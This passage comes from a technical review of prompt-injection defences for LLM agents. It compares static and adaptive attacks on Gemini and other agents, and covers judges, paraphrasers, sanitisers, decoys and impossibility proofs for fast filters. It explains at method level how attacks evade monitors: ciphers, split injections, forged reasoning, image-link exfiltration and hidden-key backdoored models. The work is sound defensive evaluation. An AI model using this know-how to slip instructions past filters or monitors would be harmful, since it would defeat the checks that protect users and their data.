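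Four of the defences change the prompt. One adds examples of injections, and another, spotlighting, marks the outside text with special tokens. A third has a second model paraphrase the outside text. After the outside text, the fourth adds a warning to Gemini not to reveal private information.

The other four raise an alarm. They are a perplexity filter, a self-reflection step in which Gemini itself checks for an injection, and two separate judge models. One judge receives the retrieved text and Gemini's response. The other receives the user's request and the response, but not the retrieved text.

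For the static test, Shi, Lin and colleagues developed the injections on undefended Gemini and then switched the defence on. For the adaptive test, they developed the injections with the defence on. The table gives the percentage success rate of each attack's best injection.

| Defence | Actor-Critic, static | Actor-Critic, adaptive | Beam Search, static | Beam Search, adaptive | TAP, static | TAP, adaptive |
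|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 46.2 | 59.8 | 34.4 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 98.4 |
| Spotlighting | 18.0 | 82.4 | 13.0 | 64.8 | 75.2 | 82.2 |
| Paraphrasing | 53.0 | 31.2 | 17.6 | 4.8 | 77.4 | 95.2 |
| Warning | 5.8 | 8.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 10.8 |
| Perplexity filter | 65.4 | 75.0 | 97.8 | 68.0 | 99.8 | 62.4 |
| Self-reflection | 44.2 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 66.2 | 18.0 | 26.0 |
| Judge with retrieved text | 68.2 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 14.8 | 37.6 | 10.8 |
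| Judge with user's request | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.0 |

Paraphrasing worked well against Beam Search, as it had against GCG's gibberish strings. It barely helped against adaptive TAP, which succeeded 95.2% of the time, compared with 100% with no defence. Since an attacker can choose TAP, paraphrasing offers little protection despite its success against Beam Search.

Static results had been much more encouraging on the previous model, Gemini 1.5, where paraphrasing cut the success rates of Actor-Critic and Beam Search attacks to 1% or less and that of TAP to about 40%. How well a defence works on one version of a model may therefore be a poor guide to how well it works on the next.

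Adaptive attacks matched or beat static ones in 16 of the 24 comparisons, but static attacks did better in the other eight. For example, adaptive attacks against the judge with the retrieved text succeeded at most 14.8% of the time, while an Actor-Critic injection developed without knowledge of that judge succeeded 68.2% of the time. Shi, Lin and colleagues suspect that some defences give the attacker's search poor feedback without making the model much safer. An attacker can always reuse an injection that works on an undefended model, so a defence should be judged by the highest figure in the row.

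By that standard, only the warning and the judge that was given the user's request succeeded. Both suit this test. The warning would hinder a user who wants Gemini to pass on a passport number, for instance to an airline. Shi, Lin and colleagues also caution that some of the defences, including the warning and the judges, probably overfit to a setting where the attacker wants a single extra tool call.

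The clearest contrast between static and adaptive testing came from training the protected model itself. Shi, Lin and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 on successful injections, then tested it on 1,799 prompts with injections developed for Gemini 2.0. The attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%. But when TAP developed new injections against Gemini 2.5, it succeeded 94.6% of the time in the calendar task. Adding the warning reduced that to 6.2%.

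### What the judges received

Both judge models in the Gemini study received Gemini's response as well as the input, so neither was an input classifier. They could check whether Gemini was about to do something wrong, which is easier than predicting this from the input alone. The results are therefore weak evidence for defences that must decide before the protected model responds.

The better judge did not receive the injection. It only had to detect that Gemini editing a calendar event did not fit the user's request for a summary. Shi, Lin and colleagues point out that this judge could fail when the attacker's goal is closer to the user's. For example, if the user asks Gemini to forward work emails, an injection that changes the recipient leads to a tool call that looks reasonable. They did not measure how often this judge flags legitimate tool calls.

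Earlier static tests on Gemini 1.5 did measure false positives for the other judge and for self-reflection. They also measured both the share of all injections that each check caught and the share it caught of those that would have worked. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, the smaller model, the two checks caught similar shares of all Actor-Critic injections, 63.6% for the judge and 65.1% for self-reflection. But the judge caught only 59.8% of the injections that would have worked, while self-reflection caught 96%, so most of the injections that self-reflection missed would have done no harm.

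The judge also flagged 82.1% of harmless emails on Flash, a higher rate than for the Actor-Critic or Beam Search injections, so it was worse than random selection at finding those attacks. With Pro, the larger version, it flagged 31.1% of the same emails, perhaps because it was also reading a different model's responses.

The harmless emails were spam, and the judge in most of these tests was ShieldGemma, a Google model trained to identify harmful content. Shi, Lin and colleagues think the spam caused its false positives. In a separate experiment with authentic emails and a different protected model, ShieldGemma had no false positives, so the rate a developer reports can depend on which test they choose.

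The wording of the self-reflection instructions also affects detection rates, which ranged from 22.8% to 81.6% across three descriptions of prompt injection. If a developer tries several prompts and reports the best, the result needs to come from attacks that were not used to choose the prompt.

### The gap in 2026

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares static and adaptive attacks on seven defences, using AgentDojo and two small open models. With Qwen3-4B as the agent, the success rate of the best static attack on each defence averaged 21.7%, compared with 41.8% for the best adaptive attack. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the adaptive average was 11.5 percentage points higher than the static one.

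The static and adaptive results are not directly comparable, because the static attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones, which were too expensive to run on that many, ran on 40. These were cases that He and colleagues chose because a simple attack had already worked on the undefended model. Some of the rise could come from that choice, or from the adaptive attacks being stronger, since the peak rose from 46.2% to 57.5% even with no defence to adapt to.

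Their averages over all the attacks make a better comparison. The table gives these averages for Qwen3-4B and the three defences that use an input classifier or a decoy model.

| Defence | Static, average | Adaptive, average | Static, best attack | Adaptive, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% | 46.2% | 57.5% |
| Prompt Guard | 10.3% | 27.9% | 31.2% | 57.5% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 5.7% | 50.0% |
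| DataSentinel | 23.4% | 27.9% | 33.6% | 50.0% |

Without a defence, the two averages are almost the same, so the adaptive test was not much harder overall. PIGuard's average nonetheless rose tenfold, to about the level of no defence. Prompt Guard and DataSentinel kept a small advantage, but with 40 cases per attack it could be chance. The Llama results follow the same pattern. He and colleagues were promoting a rival defence, which did much better in their tests, but their attacks needed no inside knowledge of the detectors. The attacks revised each injection according to how the agent responded to it.

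The problem extends beyond these seven defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) bypassed 12 defences, most with attack success rates above 90%, although most had originally reported rates near zero.

### What a sound test reports

A test needs an undefended baseline, measured with the same attacks, cases and protected model. Without one, a low attack success rate may only mean that the attacks were weak. Test results should also state what input the auxiliary model received and what the software did after an alarm, since blocking a document and deleting a sentence from it have very different consequences.

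All the rates have to be measured at the same settings, because changing a detector's threshold changes both its detection rate and its false positive rate. Evaluations should report the loss of useful work under attack alongside the attack success rate. In He and colleagues' static tests, Prompt Guard cut attack success from 33.3% to 10.3%, but the share of user tasks completed under attack also fell, from 44.5% to 25.5%. The agent did no worse on harmless inputs with Prompt Guard than without it, so measuring only benign utility would have missed the loss.

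The test should use many harmless texts that resemble what the system will read. If a detector flags none of $n$ harmless texts, its true false positive rate could be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 texts with no false positives, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000. For agents, the share of harmless tasks interrupted is more useful than the rate per text because it accounts for clustered errors.

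An evaluation should report results for both static and adaptive attacks and state how it combines them. An average over several attacks represents an attacker who picks one at random. The result for the most successful single attack better represents an attacker who has tested them beforehand. AgentDojo also allows a stricter count, in which the defence fails a case if any of the attacks succeeds, which represents an attacker who can try them all.

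Attackers differ in what they know and what they can try. The injections in the Gemini study had to work on many users without further changes. The attacks by He and colleagues targeted one case at a time and could be retried after each failure, so the two studies' success rates are not interchangeable. An attacker who sends a single email to a stranger is more like the first kind, and one who has set up a copy of the victim's assistant is more like the second.

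Reports leave out the attacker's cost more often than any other figure. Shi, Lin and colleagues estimate that a highly successful injection against undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10 to develop. The same text works on many users, so the cost per victim could be tiny. In tests by He and colleagues, one of the strongest attacks could run the defended agent 200 times for every case, which costs much more if each victim needs a new injection.

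A query count is useful only alongside the attack's success rate, because a low count can mean either that the attack was easy or that the search made no progress. Adaptive TAP needed 1,080 queries to find an injection that beat paraphrasing 95.2% of the time, and 4,320 to find its best one against undefended Gemini, so paraphrasing evidently did not increase the number of queries the attack needed. Actor-Critic's best result against the judge given the user's request took only 270 queries, but its success rate was zero.

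The cost of reaching a stated success rate, or the amount spent without reaching it, is more informative. It would also allow a fair assessment of defences that attackers can beat only with effort. Raising the price of a working injection from $10 to $1,000 would probably deter a hotel that wants to sell more dinners, but not someone trying to steal from a company's bank account.

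## Conditions for a faithful check

Let $f$ be the protected model, $x$ a piece of untrusted text and $c$ everything else the protected model receives, such as the user's request and the earlier conversation. A check tries to predict the response $f(c, x)$, or to replace $x$ with a text that leads to a safe response. The auxiliary model $g$ works from its own copy of the text, $x'$, and whatever part of the context it receives, $c'$. Its result, $g(c', x')$, is a reliable guide only under five conditions:

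1. Both models receive the same input.
2. The auxiliary model understands whatever the protected model understands.
3. The input does not control the auxiliary model's report. For a decoy model, this means that an attack must visibly disturb the output.
4. A restatement keeps the harmless content.
5. The protected model acts on the text that the auxiliary model checked, or the defence accounts for the difference.

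A check can fail to meet one of these conditions and still be right about most inputs, so the fault may go unnoticed until someone attacks the defence.

### The same input

An attacker can hide an attack in any part of the input that only the protected model receives. The auxiliary model may receive only part of a long document or only the latest message in a conversation. If the protected model accepts images and the auxiliary model accepts only text, the auxiliary model gets a transcription at best. The two models' inputs also differ if the software strips invisible characters from only one model's copy.

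*The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a classification of indirect injections, includes attacks split across several inputs. The agent comes across the pieces while doing the user's task and combines them. A classifier that scores each email or web page separately never receives the whole attack. Similarly, a human reviewer's approval means little if the review screen hides part of what the agent receives.

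The missing part can also be the user's request. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, built 4,200 pairs of work emails that differ in one clause. In one email of each pair, the clause claims that the recipient's assistant already has authority to reply. In the other, it at most says that an automatic reply would be fine. They gave the emails, without any user request, to both versions of Prompt Guard. The AUC for telling the two kinds of email apart was 0.43 for the first version and 0.59 for the second, where guessing would give 0.5.

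These scores alone don't prove that the classifiers lacked information, because a classifier trained on such claims could probably distinguish the two clauses by their wording. The test's design is stronger evidence, because no classifier can tell from the email alone whether the assistant should reply. The assistant should reply to neither email if the user asked only for a summary, and to both if the user asked it to confirm receipt.

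### Equal understanding

An attack written in a cipher or an uncommon language may pass as harmless noise if the protected model can follow it and the auxiliary model can't. SelfDefend's small models had this weakness in Bengali. A decoy must both understand the attack and be misled by the same texts as the protected model. Tests of Proxy Barrier with different pairs of models showed that size is a poor guide to whether two models are misled by the same texts.

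A more capable auxiliary model can also be wrong because it judges the text more sensibly than the protected model does. The imitation reasoning in the attack by Ye and colleagues includes a justification for breaking the rules. Plausible justifications worked 63% of the time and absurd ones 60%. A careful auxiliary model might dismiss an absurd justification as unable to persuade anyone, but the protected model would often still act on it.

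One remedy is to take the signal from the protected model itself, as Anthropic's probe does. That requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a closed model doesn't have.

### Control over the report

An auxiliary language model processes the attacker's text before writing its report, so the text can influence the report. In 2022 Beth Barnes used this weakness to get Armstrong and Gorman's evaluator to answer yes. Known-answer detection has a related weakness because its detection task shares a context with the untrusted text.

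The more text an auxiliary model can write, the more an attacker can use it to influence the protected model. An attacker may be able to lower a classifier's score, but can't use the score to pass a message to the protected model. SONAR only deletes sentences, so it can't add a new instruction. A sanitiser that rewrites a whole email can put anything in the new version, including an attacker's recommendation for a hotel restaurant.

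A decoy works only if the attack disturbs it in a way that the software can detect. He and colleagues group DataSentinel with MELON, which runs the agent a second time, hidden, and compares its behaviour in the two runs. Both defences look for an outward sign that the text has changed what a model does. He and colleagues used an automated search to find injections that make the agent carry out the attacker's task without producing such a sign, so the decoy's output looks the same as it would for a harmless text.

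### Losses in copying and summarising

A paraphraser or sanitiser has to pass on what the user needs, such as the Friday deadline in the hotel's email. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) explains why language models may fail to do this. Training reduces the average error per token, which is a different goal from getting every token of a long output right. Training a model to be helpful and concise may also encourage it to condense long, repetitive material.

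If a model copies each token correctly with probability 0.9999 and errors are independent, it reproduces a 5,000-token document perfectly only about 61% of the time.

In practice, errors are not independent, and they depend heavily on the kind of text. Wen and colleagues found that every leading model they tested became less accurate as the input grew longer. Guo and colleagues recorded 112 cases in which the model Qwen3.5 returned nothing when told to copy a string, a failure that software can at least detect easily. Of these strings, 69 repeated a single character, 43 were moderately repetitive, and none were random.

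Other errors are harder to spot. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to find and reproduce passages, one model stopped after the first sentence of a laboratory procedure, apparently because it treated the full stop as the end of the passage. A sanitiser that did this would pass the agent an incomplete document with no obvious gap.

Before fine-tuning on the task, the three small models exactly reproduced only 6%, 16% and 19% of the requested text from contracts. Afterwards, they reproduced 90%, 96% and 99%. Low scores from general-purpose models are therefore a poor guide to how well a sanitiser such as DataFilter copies text, since its developers trained it to reproduce its input. Zhang and colleagues also built an add-on that proposes a stretch of the source text and checks, token by token, how much of it the model should copy. It raised average accuracy from 52% to 70% without changing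 the models.

Sanitisers edit as well as copy. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured the damage from editing by having 19 models make a change to a document and then reverse it. One task was to split an accounting ledger into separate files by category and merge them again. Any difference from the original is an error. The table gives the similarity to the original as a percentage, averaged over 52 professional fields.

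| Model | After one edit and its reversal | After ten such pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 14.7 |

These figures probably overstate the damage a sanitiser would do, because removing one sentence from an email is much easier than reorganising a ledger. They are more worrying for a system that rewrites the same document several times. The errors were sparse but severe. Most models handled Python code without loss but did worse on ordinary language and on specialised documents such as earnings statements.

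Summaries also get worse as the source gets longer. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), people's summaries of scientific papers were more faithful than models' summaries, and the gap was more than twice as large for the longest third of the papers as for the shortest third. In *MMLDSum-LLM* (2026), GPT-5's ROUGE-L overlap with reference summaries fell from 0.37 for documents of about 4,000 tokens to 0.29 for those of about 64,000. Overlap is a rough measure because a good summary can use different words, but both results suggest that summaries are least trustworthy for long documents, where they would save the most work.

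A developer might add another model to compare the restatement with the original, but models are much better at noticing additions than omissions. *AbsenceBench* gave them an original and an edited version side by side. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that they caught insertions with F1 scores between 86.2% and 99.5%, depending on the kind of text, and that their scores fell by an average of 56.9% when they had to find omissions. The suggested cause is that missing text leaves a model's attention nothing to attend to. Marking each gap with a placeholder helped, which favours sanitisers that mask instructions instead of deleting them.

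*AbsenceBench* (2025) covers only plain deletions in texts of about 5,000 tokens, and simple software rules can solve it. Ordinary software can therefore list what a sanitiser removed if the sanitiser only deletes text. A paraphrase changes every sentence, so it has to be compared with the original by meaning. Checking one fact at a time seems to work better than asking for an overall verdict. In an example from *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a judge passed every version of a clinical note, while a fact-by-fact check identified a missing fact, and a physician agreed that it was missing. PARSE uses a similar list of facts, but an injection could get onto the list.

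### The text that the model acts on

If the protected model receives a different text from the one that was checked, the verdict is of little use. The software can cause this mismatch by accident, for instance if it scans a web page and the agent then loads the page again after an attacker has changed it.

Restating the input deliberately creates a mismatch between the text being checked and the text the protected model receives. When Ye and colleagues changed only the style of their attack, it lost most of its effect. A decoy model may therefore ignore a reworded attack, even though the original still works on the protected model once the software forwards it. A judge that receives a statement of intent is better placed, because it can object to the request regardless of style. But it assesses only what the author wants, and the protected model's response also depends on how the author wrote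 the request.

Rewriting can also make an attack stronger, as it did when Bhagwatkar and colleagues' Sanitizer turned an encoded injection into plain English. A check on the original would not cover the new version, so it is safest to check the final text, exactly as the software will forward it.

Decoys have a subtler mismatch, because the decoy and the protected model read the same untrusted text after different instructions. The defender can account for this only by testing which attacks get past the decoy and then work on the protected model.

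### What each defence depends on

| Auxiliary model | Same input | Equal understanding | Control over the report | Harmless content | Text acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | Needed | Needed | Needed, but the report is only a label or score | Not at risk, since the text stays unchanged | Usually the same text |
| Paraphrase that replaces the input | Needed for all untrusted text | Needed to carry over the meaning | Needed | Needed | A new text, which may need its own check |
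| Statement of intent, with the original forwarded | Needed | Needed | Needed | Details can go, but nothing the protected model would act on | A different text from the one judged |
| Decoy model | Needed | Needed, and the same attacks must mislead it | The attack must disturb the output visibly | Only a copying decoy must reproduce it, to avoid false alarms | The same text, after a different instruction |
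| Sanitiser | Needed | Needed | Needed, especially if it writes new text | Needed | A new text, which may need its own check |

An input classifier depends on the fewest conditions because it doesn't change the input, while a sanitiser depends on all five. Limiting the sanitiser to deletions makes the last three easier to meet, since the input can't make it write anything and software can compare the text before and after.

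### Limits on fast filters

Auxiliary models are attractive because they need little compute, but models that use less compute tend to understand less. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this trade-off is unavoidable for some protected models. They add that a filter as powerful as the protected model would not solve the problem, because someone would then have to ensure that the filter itself was safe.

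Their main theorem concerns a filter that accepts or rejects prompts. Its designers can query the protected model while building the filter, but the finished filter has no access to the model's internals and must run much faster than the model. It must also accept nearly all harmless prompts. The theorem states that for any source of many different harmless prompts, there exist a language model and a source of harmful prompts that the filter can't reliably tell from the harmless ones. The harmful prompts take about as little time to write as the harmless ones, and they make the model produce harmful output.

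The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are cryptographic puzzles that can be created quickly but take a known, much larger number of steps to solve. The steps have to run one after another, so using many computers at once doesn't help much. A puzzle conceals a harmful request inside an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has time to solve it but the filter doesn't, so the filter can't detect that the prompt contains a hidden request.

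"Much faster" here means that if the model takes time of order $t$, the theorem rules out filters that take less than about $t^{\varepsilon}$, for some $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.5 and the model needed $10^{12}$ steps, the theorem would cover filters that use fewer than about a million steps. A filter a thousand times faster than the model would use about a billion steps, so the theorem wouldn't apply to it. The theorem doesn't give a value for $\varepsilon$, so it can't show that a particular classifier is too small for a particular model.

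Ball and colleagues also prove stronger versions in which the model cooperates with the attacker. If the two share a secret key, or the model has a public key that the attacker can use, a filter can fail even if it is slower than the model. These versions need only standard assumptions about encryption.

Another theorem covers filters that edit prompts, such as paraphrasers and sanitisers. It relies on watermarks, which are hidden statistical marks in generated text that someone with a secret key can detect. If a watermark survives every edit the filter is allowed to make, an attacker who shares the key with the model can mark a harmless-looking prompt so that it still triggers harmful output after the filter edits it. The filter can't reject the marked prompt without rejecting harmless prompts too.

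That theorem depends on which edits the filter can make. A filter that cuts a page to one sentence would probably destroy any watermark and most of what the user needed. Ball and colleagues note that designers of a watermark have to assume some limit on editing, because an editor who may delete everything can always remove it. The theorem doesn't settle whether a watermark can survive every rewording that keeps the meaning.

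The models in these proofs are contrived, as Ball and colleagues acknowledge. They are designed to recover a hidden message and act on it, and otherwise behave almost exactly like an ordinary model. The theorems show that such models can exist. They don't estimate how often a filter would fail on the attacks people send to existing models, and they don't rule out a filter that works well for one of those models.

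Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real ones. Their example is a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that many people considered theoretical until thieves used it in 2016 to take more than $60 million. The comparison is a reasonable warning, because attackers already use a crude version of the same idea: ciphers that a large model can read and a small filter can't. No amount of testing on ordinary prompts can therefore prove that a small external filter is safe.

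The main theorem also does not cover filters with access to the protected model's internals. A model must uncover a hidden request before acting on it, so a probe might detect the uncovered request, though this is not guaranteed.

### Text, model and task

All five conditions assume there is a fact about what the input would do and whether that is allowed. Many defences try to determine this from the text alone. Prompt Guard 2 checks for attempts to override earlier instructions, and Soft Instruction Control tries to remove every instruction.

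The hotel's sentence about its restaurant shows why this is not enough. If the user wants a summary of the booking, an assistant that recommends the restaurant has obeyed an injection. If the user asks what the hotel wants AI assistants to do, the same sentence is the answer. Some documents consist mainly of instructions the user wants the agent to follow.

*SoK* (2026) gives a two-part definition. The model must treat the attacker's text as an instruction with high authority, and the response must violate the system prompt's policy or the user's original intent. The first part depends on the text's effect on a model and the second on its relation to a task, so a text meets neither condition by itself.

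Ye and colleagues' work on role confusion explains much of the first part. Models infer who wrote a text from its style, and this can override the tags meant to mark its source. When Ye and colleagues put ordinary user-style text inside tool-result tags on four open models, their probes still gave it a 76–88% probability of being user text and at most 20% of being tool output. In the attack that imitates private reasoning, the forged passages scored higher as reasoning (79%) than the model's real reasoning did (68%). Removing the characteristic style cut the forged passages' score to 29%.

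Six OpenAI models complied with at most 4% of harmful requests sent plainly or with standard jailbreaks. With forged reasoning, the three GPT-5 models complied with 17–52% of requests and the other three with more than 80%. Ye and colleagues suggest that a detector could compare the role a text should have with the role the probe measures. Such a detector would be specific to one model, which is appropriate if the effect is too. The researchers have tried the probes only on models with 20 to 120 billion parameters.

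Role confusion doesn't explain whether the user would want the instruction followed. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by sorting inputs into three classes: those whose instructions conflict with the higher-priority task, those whose instructions support it, and those with no relevant instructions. If a grammar tool tells a writing assistant to simplify long sentences, for example, a detector that flags all instructions would block that helpful instruction.

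AlignSentinel measures how strongly each token of the input attends to each token of the user's request inside the protected model, and a small trained network uses these measurements to classify the input. For indirect injections in eight areas, such as shopping and coding, its error rates were at most about 1%. Prompt Guard 2 missed 70–100% of the same injections, and DataSentinel wrongly flagged up to 48% of the harmless inputs in some areas. The comparison favours AlignSentinel because GPT-4o wrote both its training data and the test data. On another benchmark, the better of AlignSentinel's two versions missed 4–10% of direct attacks that broke simple rules and almost none of the injections in tool results.

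*AgentWatcher* (2026) gives a monitor written rules that reflect a similar view. Most of the rules define an injection as something that departs from the user's task, such as a request to send information to an unrelated address.

He et al. train the protected model to check whether its next action follows from the user's task, rather than whether a text looks like an injection, because an attacker can reword the text endlessly but can't change the task. In a preliminary experiment with Qwen3-4B, static attacks of unfamiliar kinds succeeded 19.6% of the time after ordinary training on attacks. Adding reasoning about the task reduced this to 4.2%, but an adaptive attack still succeeded 27.5% of the time, down from 40.0%. Their full method, RETA, also trains on a wider variety of attacks, and it kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10%.

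RETA rewards the model for tool calls that it can derive from the user's task alone. This rule suits AgentDojo, where outside text seldom contains instructions the agent needs. It works less well when the agent has to follow an installation guide, because a request to install a program doesn't specify which commands to run. A looser rule would let the agent follow the guide, but it would also let the agent follow any step an attacker had added.

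Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that some version of this problem will always remain. In their example, the sender of an email asks for a travel refund and claims that the head of department has approved it. The agent should pay if the claim is true and refuse if it is false, but the text is the same either way. An attacker can always make a claim that would justify the action if it were true, and a defender who rejects all such claims will block honest people too. Ball and colleagues' filters lack the time to find what a prompt contains, whereas here even unlimited computation on the email would not show whether the claim is true.

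Current models fail well before they reach that limit. When the user had asked only for a summary, a 70-billion-parameter Llama replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority and 49.8% of those that didn't. The false claim made little difference, so the model's main failure was not respecting the user's request. SecAlign, a version trained to resist injections, did worse, replying to 88.2% and 85.1% respectively. A check that compared the proposed reply with the user's request could catch all of these errors. The request alone can't settle the refund case, so the agent would have to look up the approval in a record that the email's sender can't edit.

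## Using the checks in deployed systems

Every check described so far is sometimes wrong. The harm from these errors depends largely on where the developer puts the check and what the software does with the result.

### Where the check runs

In a chatbot without tools, the user's message is the only untrusted text, so one check covers everything. An agent also needs a check on each tool result, which can mean dozens of checks in one task. Anthropic, for example, scans all untrusted content that enters Claude's context window. The software can reuse the results of some checks. If a thousand employees open the same unchanged web page, a classifier that scores the page alone has to run only once, but a sanitiser that takes the user's request into account has to run again for each request.

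A check can also run just before the agent acts, comparing the proposed tool call with the user's request. If the user asked for a summary of a hotel's email and the agent is about to book a table at the hotel's restaurant, the mismatch is obvious however the hotel worded the instruction in its email. But the check can't catch an instruction that only makes the agent praise the restaurant in the summary, because that involves no tool call.

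Some output does harm without a tool call. Willison (2023) points out in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* that an injection can make an assistant put private data into the web address of an image. Displaying the image then sends the data to the attacker's server, as does clicking a link built the same way. A check on actions therefore has to cover links and images too, and Willison would allow links only to approved addresses.

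Checking actions prevents some useful work. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports a loss of 8.6 percentage points on AgentDojo from enforcing rules on tool calls, even with a simulated person approving the calls that needed approval.

### What a flag triggers

When a check flags something, the software can block the text, remove the suspect part, issue a warning or ask a person to decide. Blocking is reasonable where losing a document would do little harm. If the software removes part of the text, it should at least tell the user that something is missing.

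Willison generally distrusts AI filters but makes an exception for a model that warns users when someone may be tricking them into copying out their own data. Mistakes do the least harm when a model only warns, so the developer can make it overcautious.

When software asks users to approve actions, Willison expects them to learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) likewise warn that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions. In the earlier example of a company that receives 10,000 emails a day, someone would review about 106 alarms for each real attack, and would have good reason to expect the next alarm to be false. The software should ask rarely and show exactly what is about to happen, such as which document is going to which address.

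Anthropic's browser extension lets Claude act without asking the user when it assesses an action as lower-risk. Anthropic says an automated check blocks or stops anything that looks unsafe. In 2023, Willison was nervous about this kind of arrangement because attackers look for the rare cases that a risk estimate gets wrong.

### When the check itself fails

A check can time out, crash or return something the software can't read. The decoy program little-canary lets all text through when its decoy is unavailable, which engineers call failing open. The assistant keeps working, but anyone who can crash the check can get past it. This is a realistic risk, since some repetitive strings made Qwen3.5 return nothing.

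Software that fails closed blocks any text that it could not check. An attacker can then stop the agent by crashing the check, and ordinary faults can stop it too. If the check fails on 0.5% of items and each failure ends the task, a task with 50 tool results has a 22% chance of ending early. Retrying helps with random faults but not with a text that crashes the check every time.

Another option is to let the agent read the text but limit what it can do afterwards. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) suggests an "untrusted mode" in which the agent can read untrusted content but can't, for example, leave the page. The same restriction would suit an assistant whose check has stopped working. The user would still get a summary of the hotel's email, but the assistant would send nothing until the check worked again.

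### Delay and cost

A language model reads text much faster than it writes it, so the delay depends mainly on how much the auxiliary model writes. The table estimates the delay for a 4,000-token web page, using Meta's measured speed for the larger Prompt Guard 2 and assuming that the other models write 100 tokens per second.

| Check | What it writes | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | A score for each of eight segments | 0.1 seconds in parallel, 0.7 in sequence |
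| Decoy that returns a short key | About ten tokens | 0.1 seconds, plus the time to process the page |
| Decoy that repeats the page | 4,000 tokens | 40 seconds |
| Sanitiser that rewrites the page | About 4,000 tokens | 40 seconds |

Classifiers and decoys can run while the protected model is working, as long as the software holds back the model's answer and any actions until the check's result arrives. A sanitiser has to run first, because the protected model takes the sanitiser's output as its input.

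Bhagwatkar and colleagues measured the Sanitizer's effect on whole tasks. Under attack, AgentDojo runs took 20,811 seconds with it and 5,918 without, about the same slowdown as in runs without attacks. The median number of output tokens rose to 2.67 times the undefended figure. They also report that, under attack, the Sanitizer is 2.5 times as fast as CaMeL, a system that restricts what data an agent can use in each action. The difference was much smaller without attacks, when the Sanitizer took 700 seconds and CaMeL 839.

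### Combining two checks

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of attacks. It is tempting to multiply the rates and conclude that only 1% get past both. The correct formula is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(A \text{ misses}) \times P(B \text{ misses} \mid A \text{ misses})$$

The second factor is 10% only if the errors are independent. If both checks struggle with the same attacks, it can be far higher.

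Suppose a system runs two checks on 1,000 attacks, 900 in plain English and 100 in a cipher. Each check misses 2% of the English attacks and 82% of the ciphered ones, or 100 attacks (10%) in total. If errors are independent within each group, both checks miss 0.04% of the English attacks and about 67% of the ciphered ones. About 68 attacks then get past both checks, compared with the 10 expected if errors were independent across all attacks. An attacker who notices the pattern will send only ciphered attacks and get past both checks about two times in three.

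A second check also adds false alarms. Two checks that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless texts will together wrongly flag up to 2%.

Two checks are less likely to miss the same attack if they use different evidence, for example if one inspects the text and the other the proposed action. Using a different model isn't always enough. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a computer from screenshots, with a second model checking the first one's output. By altering the pixels of an advertising banner, they made the first model return reasoning and screen coordinates that looked legitimate to the second, which was relying on evidence the attacker had influenced.

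### Is a filter a security boundary?

In 2022, Willison argued that a second model can't provide a security boundary, meaning a restriction that holds whatever the attacker writes. In his view, a filter that works 99% of the time is no good because attackers will search for the remaining 1%. Unlike with a fix for SQL injection, developers can't know whether the protection from a second model is complete. Willison cites an attack by Marco Bueno that targets both the detector and the main model.

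He also compares AI filters with the filters on early web forums, which removed anything resembling HTML, the code that formats web pages. This stopped some attacks, but people could no longer discuss HTML there. A filter for prompt injection could similarly prevent a translation tool from translating his own article.

Willison conceded that a 95% effective defence might be good enough for some applications. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make the usual case for filters, which is that an attacker has to deceive both the main model and the detector. This makes an attack harder but doesn't guarantee protection.

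Each position is right about a different kind of attacker. An attacker who can keep trying will probably find the 1% of attempts that get through. One who can test attacks privately has an even better chance, because a text that gets past one copy of a filter will usually get past every other copy.

A filter stops people who reuse published attacks without testing them, and other attackers need more effort to get past it. This makes it worth putting in front of an assistant that summarises email, but does not justify letting the assistant make payments without any other safeguard.

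### A filter that only has to recognise three secrets

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* reports a 2026 test of nine configurations against more than 20,000 attacks. Swept AI, a company that sells security testing, hid three secrets in a system prompt: an authentication token, a database access ID and an escalation code. An automated attacker sent ten prompts per round and revised them based on the replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro powered both the attacker and the defended chatbot.

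Each secret that appeared word for word in a reply added 0.30 to its score. The chatbot's name added 0.10, and each run of seven or more words from the system prompt added 0.05. The table shows when the score first reached 0.9.

| Defence | Round |
|---|---|
| None | By round 9 |
| Fixed patterns and a model classifier on the input | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Tags around the user's text | 84 |
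| Instructions ranking the system prompt above the user | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Output filter | Not in 500 rounds |
| Everything combined | Not in 500 rounds |
| Everything except the output filter | Not in 500 rounds, but with small leaks |

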